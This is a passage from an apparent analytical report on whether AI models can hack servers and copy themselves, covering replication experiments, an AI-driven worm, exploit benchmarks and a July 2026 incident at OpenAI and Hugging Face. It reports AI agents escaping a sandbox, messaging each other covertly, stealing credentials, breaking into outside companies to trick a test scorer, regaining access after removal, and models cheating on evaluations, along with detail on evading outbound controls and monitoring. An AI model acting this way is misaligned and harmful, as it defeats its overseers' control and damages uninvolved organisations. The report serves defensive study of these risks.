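To test whether copies could make further copies, the researchers saved the state of a machine after a successful run and used it to attack a new target that had a different flaw. The 122-billion-parameter model produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs on the second hop (9%) and in 6 of 94 on the third (6%). These figures again exclude refusals.

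The decline came after the model had broken in. It gained full control in 64% of runs on the first hop, 94% on the second and 96% on the third, probably because the later targets were easier for it. But among runs with full control, only 9% on the second hop and 7% on the third led to a working copy, compared with 30% on the first. This may be because a machine that an AI agent set up is a messier starting point than one that researchers set up, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

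At these rates, about one chain in 900 would complete all three hops if each copy had only one attempt. But a copy can keep trying until someone removes it, so how long it lasts matters more than its chance of success on any single attempt.

The researchers also ran a chain without saved states, on four machines rented from three cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each machine had one 80 GB accelerator. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single set of instructions on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. The model broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the instructions. The copies did the same until one was running on the fourth machine. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each on average. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

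This chain is the study's most striking result, but it is a single success, and the study gives no success rate for it. If each hop had the same one-in-three chance of success that this model had in the main tests, three hops in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. Every machine also used the same name for the next target, so the copies never had to search for it.

A copy can cross a border as easily as it can move within a data centre, but defenders trying to remove it might need help from companies and police in each country involved.

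### Whether a model could find its next machine

Most of the outside criticism concerned how far the results apply beyond the laboratory. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence calls the experiment a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He expects criminals to use AI to speed up familiar attacks well before a leading model spreads across the internet on its own. He also thinks a model as powerful as Claude Mythos Preview would need too much hardware to replicate. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School describes the result as "more a worm with a planner attached", but he considers the speed of improvement new.

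Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would attract attention. This is a good objection for office networks, but it is weaker for AI clusters, where people often move files of that size, and for smaller models. At one gigabit per second, the 122-billion-parameter model's 119 GB would take about 16 minutes to transfer, and a 4-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model would take about two minutes.

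According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade's researchers agree that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately, though they expect improving AI agents to get past more of them. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have accelerators and that current open-weight models can reach and exploit. They did not test this, and they expect a model would need a better harness to find such servers.

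Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director and one of the study's authors, responded to the hardware objection in The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *All Compute Is Food*. He agreed that most computers on the internet could not run a capable model, and called this a significant limitation. He still considers replication a concern because millions of suitable chips exist and a model needs to find only some of them. He thinks finding them is "somewhat difficult" but may not be very difficult, since an intruder could target developers who already have access to such machines. To reduce the risk, he wants cloud companies to monitor their systems closely and know who their customers are.

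The ShadowRay attacks and the survey of open Ollama servers partly support Ladish, since people found many exposed AI machines. But in both cases people had chosen one type of software to look for, and nobody tested whether an open-weight model could plan and carry out the search by itself. Air and colleagues showed that a model could do the steps before and after a search, so the search is the largest untested part of the process.

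### Copying speed and time to detection

Making one copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that companies took to detect an intruder, a figure from an older Mandiant report. Kutscher gives 14 days for 2025. In 14 days, a copy that never failed and always had another target ready could make 336 to 672 more.

Palisade built a public simulator to show what growth would look like with an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours in this scenario, which the researchers describe as an upper limit. The number is about what one would expect if every copy made one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeded 81% of the time. There would be 16 rounds, and the population would grow by a factor of 1.81 in each:

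1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,000

Even with unlimited targets, this is probably too high. Opus 4.6 achieved the 81% success rate, but the copies it made were Qwen models, and they would have to make the next generation. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model had a 19% success rate on its first hop. With that rate, the same calculation gives 1.19¹⁶, or about 16 copies. Maintaining the 81% rate would require each copy to be as capable as Opus, whose weights were not available to copy.

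The supply of targets is an even bigger problem for the scenario. In the study, the 122-billion-parameter model ran on two accelerators, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000 accelerators, all on machines as poorly defended as the test targets.

As a rough calculation, suppose that each attempt takes an hour and 6% succeed, as on the third hop. A copy would then need about 16 hours of attempts to make one successor. If it stays on its machine for 14 days on average, it has a little over 13 days left to find a suitable target. The population would grow if the search took less time than that and shrink if it took more. The true average stay on an accelerator server could be much shorter or longer, but the search would still matter far more than the copying. If each attempt took a minute instead of an hour, the copy would gain less than a day for its search. If defenders halved its average stay,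 it would lose a week.

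## Attack tests on larger networks and hardened software

Each model in the Palisade experiment attacked one machine at a known address that had an easily exploited flaw and no defences. Other groups published harder tests in 2026. Some used whole networks, some mixed sound software with flawed software, and some left software's usual protections on. Most of these tests stop at the break-in, but a University of Toronto group also measured how well an AI-driven worm copied itself.

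### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues built an isolated imitation of a company network from 33 virtual machines, which stood in for servers, office computers and small connected devices. They planted at least one weakness in each machine, either a published flaw or a common mistake such as a default password. The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection, and every machine could reach every other.

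The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80 GB accelerator. The researchers started a single copy, told it nothing about the network's layout or weaknesses, and let it run for about a week. They did this 15 times, and the table adds up the attempts.

| Stage | Attempts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a machine | 954 | – |
| Identified its weakness | 785 | 82% |
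| Gained administrator rights | 346 | 44% |
| Started a working copy | 306 | 88% |

Only 32% of the worm's attempts produced a copy, but it could keep trying and made about 20 copies per run. It took about five days to reach half the network. In a run that Guan and colleagues present as representative, it spread to 27 machines in a week.

This is much slower than WannaCry, which used the same exploit on every target and spread within hours. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of requests to its model for each target and made only about nine attempts a day across the whole network. Defenders would have more time to react, but perhaps not enough, because five days is still shorter than the nine-day median that Mandiant found for victims who discovered an intruder themselves.

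In about two thirds of the failed break-ins, the model found the weakness and chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty code. Models that write better code should therefore do better on the same machines, even if they are no better at planning an attack.

The worm's success rate varied widely by type of target. It succeeded in 72% of cases where it had to turn an ordinary Linux login into administrator rights, and in 63% where it attacked a flawed network service. Its rates were between 34% and 49% for web applications, gaining administrator rights on Windows, and password-based attacks. Guan and colleagues think the Linux rate was higher because models have seen more examples of Linux attacks in training. The higher rate is a concern for accelerator servers, which mostly run Linux.

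The worm did about as well against common mistakes (55%) as against published flaws (52%), so full patching would still have left it many ways to break in.

### Flaws newer than the model

Guan and colleagues also tested the worm on three more machines, whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The worm could look up public information about these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). This suggests that an old model can remain dangerous even after owners fix the flaws it learned about in training.

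Two of these machines had flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user become administrator, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on them. The third had a flaw in a notebook program, which lets users write and run code in a web browser, and the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts. People who work with AI often use such programs on machines with accelerators.

Guan and colleagues conclude that the worm could start exploiting a new flaw within hours of its publication, before most owners have installed the fix. If they are right, even a model that nobody updates could benefit from slow patching for years.

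### Copies without their own accelerators

Only five of the 33 machines counted as having an accelerator. A copy on any other machine ran only the worm's program and sent its requests to a model elsewhere. Most copies were incomplete because the model's weights never reached the new machine.

This arrangement makes spreading easier because only about one machine in seven needs an accelerator. It also avoids the main weakness of an agent that uses stolen access to a commercial model, since no company can cancel a key. But the copies still depend on the few machines with accelerators, so defenders who cleaned those machines would disable the rest unless the copies could reach an accelerator outside the network. The researchers assumed the copies could do this, and supplied outside accelerators at the start to represent earlier victims.

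The main runs also left out installing the model, a step that matters for replication. Guan and colleagues had only 30 accelerators for all their experiments, so every copy used a shared pool in the laboratory. They tested installation separately on machines with real accelerators, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts (69%, 95% confidence interval about 51–82%). They also warn that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would from a single machine.

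The 88% success rate for copying is not comparable with the much lower Palisade rates, because the Toronto model had ready-made tools for setting up a copy, while the models in the Palisade tests had to do more of the work themselves.

The biggest difference from a real network was that every machine was vulnerable. The worm made about three new copies a day. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, and the worm had spent equal effort on every machine, it would have made at most about one copy every three days. The rate would have been even lower because fewer copies would have been searching. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find rare targets or survive active monitoring.

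### Three hundred servers with one flaw each

A Fudan University test came closer to a search for rare weaknesses. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, gave 19 models only a server's address and general security tools. Each server ran one program with a published flaw that let outsiders run their own code. A model succeeded if it got control of the server.

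The researchers built ten servers for each of 30 flaws, 300 in all. For each flaw, the flawed program ran beside one sound program on the five easier servers and beside three on the five harder ones. On the harder servers, a model had more programs to examine and more chances to waste time on the wrong one.

The weakest model succeeded on 10.7% of the 300 servers (about 32) and the strongest on 69.3% (about 208). Models with greater general ability tended to do better. The strongest models failed mainly because they had limited tools and used them poorly, so better tools could raise their scores without any change to the models.

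The share of servers an intruder can enter therefore depends heavily on the intruder. Of these same 300 servers, one model could enter 11% and another could enter 69%. A survey that finds an open flaw on 9% of servers gives only an upper limit on the share that a particular model could enter through those flaws.

The harder servers had more distractions but no stronger defences. All 300 had the standard memory protections that operating systems switch on by default, so the test can't measure how much those protections helped. None of the targets had defences that reacted to an attack. Luo and colleagues note that real networks often have active defences and honeypots (decoy machines that raise an alarm when an intruder interacts with them), which would affect the success rates.

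### Software protections switched off and on

Modern software includes protections that make a flaw harder to exploit even when the owner hasn't installed the fix. One protection moves a program's code and data to random places in memory, so an attacker can't predict where anything is. Another puts a secret value next to sensitive data and stops the program if the value changes.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) measured how much such protections help. The benchmark has 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript), and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). In each task, the model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to produce a working exploit.

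The researchers first ran every task with the protections off. They then switched the protections on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Solved, protections off | Solved again, protections on | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% |
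| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Across all the models, the protections cut successes from 369 to 69, a fall of 81%. This is the clearest measurement of any defence in these tests, but it probably overstates the effect. A model that solves a task once may fail the next time by chance, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks without the protections to see how often that happened.

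The protections worked less well against stronger models. The four weakest lost all their successes, while Mythos Preview kept more than a quarter of its successes. The effect also varied by type of software, with 15% of successes remaining for ordinary programs, 23% for V8 and 33% for the Linux kernel. The kernel figure rests on only 36 successes, but it is worrying because the kernel separates programs running on the same machine.

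More time also helped the strongest model, Mythos Preview. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour. This matters for replication because a copy on an unwatched machine could keep trying for days.

The models often got in through a flaw other than the one in the task. GPT-5.5 took control of the target in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different weakness, usually one it found nearby. Fixing only the flaw that CISA lists may therefore not keep such a model out of the program.

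GPT-5.5 used only about $35 of computing per task, counting failures, or roughly $260 for each exploit that worked with the protections off.

### How far the open models are behind

These results are less alarming for replication today than they look, because a model can only copy weights it can get. The open-weight model in the test, GLM-5.1, solved four of 898 tasks, and none with the protections on. OpenAI's normal safety filters stopped every GPT-5.5 attempt when the researchers turned them back on, but nobody can impose such filters on a downloaded model.

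The gap may not last long. AISI reported in July 2026 that the newer open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule.

The closed model GPT-6 Astra has since scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article comparing published scores. Mythos Preview scored 17.5% in May, with 157 successes. The two figures are not directly comparable because the newer test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), used a revised set of 869 tasks and limited the amount of text the model could produce, but not its time. OpenAI also doesn't specify in its description whether the protections were on. The revised version keeps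 the test environment offline, which is sensible because the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began during an ExploitGym run.

A model can also score higher on old flaws if it read about them in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a similar test built from known V8 flaws, but noze reports that it scored 39.0% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. In one of the older tasks, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from its training and used that. A score based on recent flaws better indicates what a model could do to a server whose owner installs fixes promptly.

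### Hardened targets

OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in two widely used, well-protected products, a browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once.

It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. Against the kernel, it took under 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to become administrator.

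The same model had less dramatic results in tests by Irregular, a company that measures the hacking abilities of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware (38%), up from 34 (15%) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any of the seven in the top category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

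Astra may have had different amounts of time and help in the two sets of tests, or "hardened" may have meant different things. Either way, strong software protections still stop most attempts, but a determined effort with the best closed model can get past some of these protections in a day or two. A server's owner can't rely on them indefinitely, especially if open-weight models match that model within a year.

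### The UK institute's simulated company networks

An intruder who takes over one program often still has to move through the network to reach an accelerator, because the machine exposed to the internet is often not the one with the chips. AISI tests this on "ranges", simulated networks that experts build for practice attacks. The Last Ones is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system and takes seven.

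*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing the models could use added a similar amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

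In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders or defensive tools, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show how far a model can get inside an undefended network, not how often it would succeed against a company with a security team.

AISI said in May 2026 that it was developing ranges with active defences. Its July comparison of open and closed models still used undefended ranges, and by 26 October it had posted no results from defended ones on its blog. The effect of adding defenders to these networks is therefore unknown.

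AISI has one small result from a system with working alarms. It used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its cloud research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. AISI found that a basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. This was an authorised search by insiders that involved no break-in from outside, and better products may do better. Still, owners can't assume that an alerting system they have bought will detect an AI agent.

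AISI has also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which makes any single score less certain. Agents' actions in its ranges at least affect only a simulation, whereas in its tests with live internet access, AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations.

### Networks with decoys and security software

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), another Fudan test, did include some defences. It used eight company-like networks with 156 machines in total. Some networks had honeypots, and some had security software on the machines. Many machines were unreachable from the entry point, so an agent had to take over one machine to get to the next. A separate set of tasks had 110 flaws in 15 real web applications.

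The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks and 16.1% of those on the web applications. With hints about the location and type of the weaknesses, its scores rose to 46.3% and 33.0%. Finding weaknesses was therefore much of the difficulty, which fits the view that the search for targets is a major obstacle to replication.

The agents often set off honeypots and left other warning signs, but they sometimes got past the security software by changing their attack code. Liu and colleagues conclude that current systems cannot yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

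Only some of the networks had these defences, and the networks differed in other ways, so comparing their scores would not show what effect the defences had. A honeypot protects the rest of a network only if someone acts on its alarm.

### The effect of each kind of defence

None of these tests kept the network and the model the same while varying the defences, such as how much of the network was patched, how strict its access rules were, which machines could connect to each other, or how it was monitored. Such a test would provide the most useful evidence on how much server security limits replication. ExploitGym comes closest, but Wang and colleagues varied only the protections inside individual programs, and only for the break-in. The evidence for every other defence is indirect.

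Patching would have closed the planted flaw on all 300 Fudan servers. On the Toronto network it would have closed only some of the openings, because the worm was as good at using default passwords and similar mistakes as it was at using unpatched flaws. Patching also does less against a model like Astra, which can find flaws that have no fix. No test has measured how spread changes when a given share of machines, such as 70% or 95%, is up to date.

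Access rules may limit spread as much as patching does. The Toronto worm's password attacks often depended on having already found a usable password on another machine. Giving each machine its own passwords and limiting what each login can do would remove many of those chances to spread.

Guan and colleagues think that even a basic division of their network into separate parts would have greatly slowed the worm, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The better evidence for isolation is that they kept the worm inside the laboratory throughout, using controls on the physical computers underneath the virtual machines. Because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, they did not rely on any safeguard on a machine it controlled. Nobody had told the worm to escape, so the containment did not face a determined attack.

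An intruder with administrator rights can switch off outbound traffic rules on the server itself, but has to defeat separate equipment too if the rules are enforced there. OpenAI tested Astra against three programs of the kind that filter outgoing traffic, and gave it their source code. Astra got past one, and GPT-5.6 Sol got past none. Three programs are far too few for a general estimate.

The evidence is thinnest for monitoring. The Toronto researchers deliberately gave their worm no way to hide, and it left traces that a monitoring system could look for. In a small set of exercises by Irregular, Astra succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evading detection. Hiding may therefore be harder for current models than breaking in, at least where monitoring is in place.

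A direct experiment would require many runs. Suppose a model takes over an undefended network in 60% of runs, and a defence cuts this to 30%. Researchers would need about 40 runs with the defence and 40 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. AISI reported ten attempts per model on each range, and the Toronto group completed 15 week-long runs. Testing five defences separately against the same undefended network would take about 240 runs, and testing them in combination would take more.

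## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Both companies had security staff and working alarms, which most of the laboratory networks lacked. The case shows how several layers of real defences fared against hundreds of agents that had a great deal of computing power and attacked for days.

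The agents broke in to get better scores on the ExploitGym tasks OpenAI had given them, not to replicate. OpenAI (2026) first concluded that they wanted the test solutions, and Hugging Face thought the same. But METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents could already produce the answers but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

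OpenAI had left out the safeguards it normally gives customers to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's usual instructions and harness can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these tests. The instructions and harness do not affect whether a server withstands an attack.

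### No sign that agents moved any weights

None of the published accounts describes agents copying a model's weights. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI lists the data, source code and credentials that the agents took. It mentions weights only when describing how it secured those of the research model behind most of the attack, and it does not explicitly say that the agents took none. The largest download whose size OpenAI gives was a 731 MB file of test material. The smallest version of the 27-billion-parameter model from the Palisade tests is about 18 times that size, and a five-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would be about 3,400 times that size.

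The models kept running on OpenAI's accelerators. The outside machines ran only small programs that carried out the agents' commands, much like most of the copies in the Toronto experiment. OpenAI could therefore stop any agent by ending its run. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the case differs from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory. One difference is that the worm copied itself, so nobody could switch it off from one place.

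The agents did complete some of the other work that replication requires. They found a way onto the internet, took over strangers' machines, collected credentials and kept their access for days. They didn't need to find accelerators, and the Hugging Face machines they controlled processed datasets, which doesn't normally require accelerators.

### From the first alert to the last

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The date the attack ended, 13 July, comes from Hugging Face's timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises.

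| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator rights over a service that many research jobs share |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The shared service breaks down, and responders find the intrusion, rebuild the service and fix some of its weaknesses |
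| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on a Hugging Face machine |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrative access to several Hugging Face clusters |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off network access and the attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
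| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them found an unintended way to exchange messages and used it to share discoveries and stolen credentials, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents ran commands on 41 of the company's "workers", programs that process datasets. In under 13 hours, they got from a single worker to administrative access in several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages together.

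Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). These failures did little to protect the company, because the agents could keep trying. If only one action in a thousand had given them new access, 17,600 actions would still have done so about 18 times.

The evidence has some gaps. Hugging Face reconstructed the sequence of events largely from logs on one machine that the agents had used as a base. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the account of the missed alerts comes from OpenAI alone.

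### The shared service with a route to the internet

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no direct internet access. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches software packages from the internet and stores copies. The agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them use it to contact other sites.

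On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, and the agent then went through Artifactory instead. Limiting a server to one approved address isolates it only if the program at that address can't forward requests.

One way to control downloads on an AI cluster is to keep an internal store of approved models. The store would serve much the same function as Artifactory did here, so it could become a route out of the cluster unless separate equipment strictly limited what it could fetch.

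Patching could not have closed the routes out of the sandbox, because JFrog did not know about the flaws. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog has since released fixes for eight flaws that it credits to OpenAI. OpenAI could still have limited the damage. It had given many research jobs the same Artifactory login, and on 26 June the agents turned that login into administrator rights.

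On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew of and restricted the requests that agents could make. These repairs slowed the agents down. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but by just after midnight on 8 July agents had found another way out, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. They took longer to regain administrator rights. After failed attempts on 9 July, they succeeded on 13 July through a different flaw.

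One repair therefore held for two days and the other for about a week. Most organisations take longer than that to install a fix. If other agents are as persistent, closing one flaw at a time will mostly delay them, and defenders will have to use the delay to find out how the agents got in and what else they can reach.

### How one foothold became several clusters

The agents entered Hugging Face through the workers that open datasets uploaded by users. They exploited two kinds of weakness in the workers' software, one that exposed secrets stored on the machine and one that let outsiders run commands. OpenAI describes both as zero-days. To upload their data, the agents used some of the 14 working user credentials they had found in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Protecting those credentials better might not have prevented the attack, because anyone can open a free Hugging Face account.

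Hugging Face's isolation and access rules then failed to keep the agents on the workers. The security company SecureLayer7 writes that one stored secret exposed 136 keys. Hugging Face had also set up several clusters to accept the same credential, which gave full administrator rights on each. An intruder should have needed a separate way into each cluster. A signing key stolen from Microsoft had caused a similar problem in 2023.

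Narrower permissions stopped some attempts. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the attack, took the temporary credentials of one worker's machine. With them it could read information about that machine and the program running there, but Hugging Face's system refused its requests for wider lists and stored secrets. The research model's agents got further because they found more powerful credentials.

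According to SecureLayer7, permission limits also blocked every real attempt to change Hugging Face's cloud resources. This is encouraging for efforts to limit replication, because an intruder who can't create new machines in a victim's account can only use the ones already running there. But the agents may not have tested these limits very hard. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the timeline, said the agents had made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result.

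The agents could also start new programs on machines already in the clusters. If one of those machines had held enough memory for a model, the limits on creating new machines would not have mattered.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean. The agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the benchmarks. The limited damage is weak evidence that Hugging Face had protected everything else well, since the agents were looking for test material and had no use for the rest.

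### The barrier between Modal's customers

The agents ran much of the attack from a machine at Modal, a cloud company. One of Modal's customers was hosting a test application that anyone on the internet could use without logging in. On 9 July the agents took full control of that customer's container, the isolated environment in which the application ran, and kept using it as a base outside OpenAI.

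The agents did not break out of the container into Modal's own systems. Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". Modal has an interest in saying so, and the agents had little reason to try, since the container already gave them what they needed. Still, the case fits the record of cloud breaches, in which the barriers between customers usually hold and intruders get in through customers' own mistakes.

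This kind of isolation protects the other customers but doesn't remove the intruder. A replicating model could stay in one customer's container until the customer noticed, if the container had an accelerator and enough memory. The agents controlled this container for at least four days.

### Alerts without a fast enough response

OpenAI's monitoring tool detected a program scanning the internal network and raised an alert on 27 June, just a day after the agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the test could go on. OpenAI opened a security incident only after Artifactory broke down a week later.

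OpenAI already had some of the information it needed. The team that noticed unauthorised internet access in late May had seen an agent exchanging messages through Artifactory, but the leaders who handled the July breakdown did not realise how much this mattered. After the tests resumed, OpenAI took another 12 days to detect that agents were attacking its systems again. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

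The final alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. A same-day response would be quick for most companies, but in those five and a half hours the agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI storage service, took over the server that Artifactory ran on and created a new administrator account.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out suspicious events, flagged the attack, and the security team cut off access about 46 hours after the agents' first command on a worker. That was much faster than Mandiant's nine-day median for intrusions that victims found themselves, but the agents had reached several clusters in less than 13 hours. They did this over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

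For comparison, each hop in Palisade's chain across four countries took about 54 minutes. At that pace, 46 hours would allow about 50 hops, if every copy succeeded without having to search for a suitable machine.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A company without such a model ready would lose time at a critical point in its response.

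Removing the agents did not always keep them out. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model found secret material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to restore their administrator access. Responders also had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. If a replicating system left similar material behind, a later copy could return to a machine after the owner had removed the first copy.

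### A published kernel flaw inside OpenAI

The agents took over the server that ran Artifactory without a zero-day. They noticed that its Linux kernel had a recently published flaw, found a public exploit for it, adapted it to the machine and gained administrator rights. From there they could move through the connected systems and gain full control of a research cluster. The takeover happened after the Hugging Face attack and played no part in it.

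It is a clear case of patch lag at a leading AI laboratory. OpenAI calls the flaw "recent" but does not say how many days the server had gone unpatched, so the company may have been no slower to patch than others. But few organisations have more reason to patch quickly than one that runs hacking tests on AI models, and this server supported those tests.

Like the Toronto worm, the agents could look up a new flaw without already knowing about it. Cutting off internet access would have made that harder, so the failure of that defence made slow patching more dangerous.

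### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began its response on 20 July by blocking ExploitGym completely and removing most of the research environment's outside connections. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack. It also encrypted the model and restricted access to it.

The plan it published on 26 August covers most of the layers that had failed:

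- **Isolation.** Risky code must run in a separate virtual machine, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster.
- **Outbound controls.** Research systems may contact only a short list of approved destinations, and the software running there should not be able to change the rules.
- **Monitoring.** New sensors watch the underlying servers, and decoys raise an alarm when an intruder touches them.
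- **Response.** For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

If OpenAI had followed the last rule in June and treated the alert as severe, it would probably have stopped the test, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that this monitoring had previously concentrated on OpenAI staff's use of advanced models and on the company's most important training runs. No reasoning monitor was running on these tests. OpenAI believes that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident. The method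 also helps only whoever runs the model. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its machines but had no access to their reasoning until it recovered their logs.

Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was developing models more slowly while it overhauled its systems. The company had paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

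OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after another research model gained limited internet access. This was less than four weeks after OpenAI had published its plan for new defences, and it had not finished all the upgrades. In October, it ended live internet access for its most advanced models during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

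By November, OpenAI had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company now monitors all internal use of models that have access to tools. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the publication that EconoTimes describes, OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first stopped tests, though much of that time probably went on working out what was happening.

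### Ordinary weaknesses or unusual skill

On one reading, good security practice would have prevented most of the incident. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, matches the stages of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers can already switch on. The agents produced a lot of detectable activity, relied on credentials that people had left in public, and spread because one credential gave them too much access. OpenAI also ignored a correct warning.

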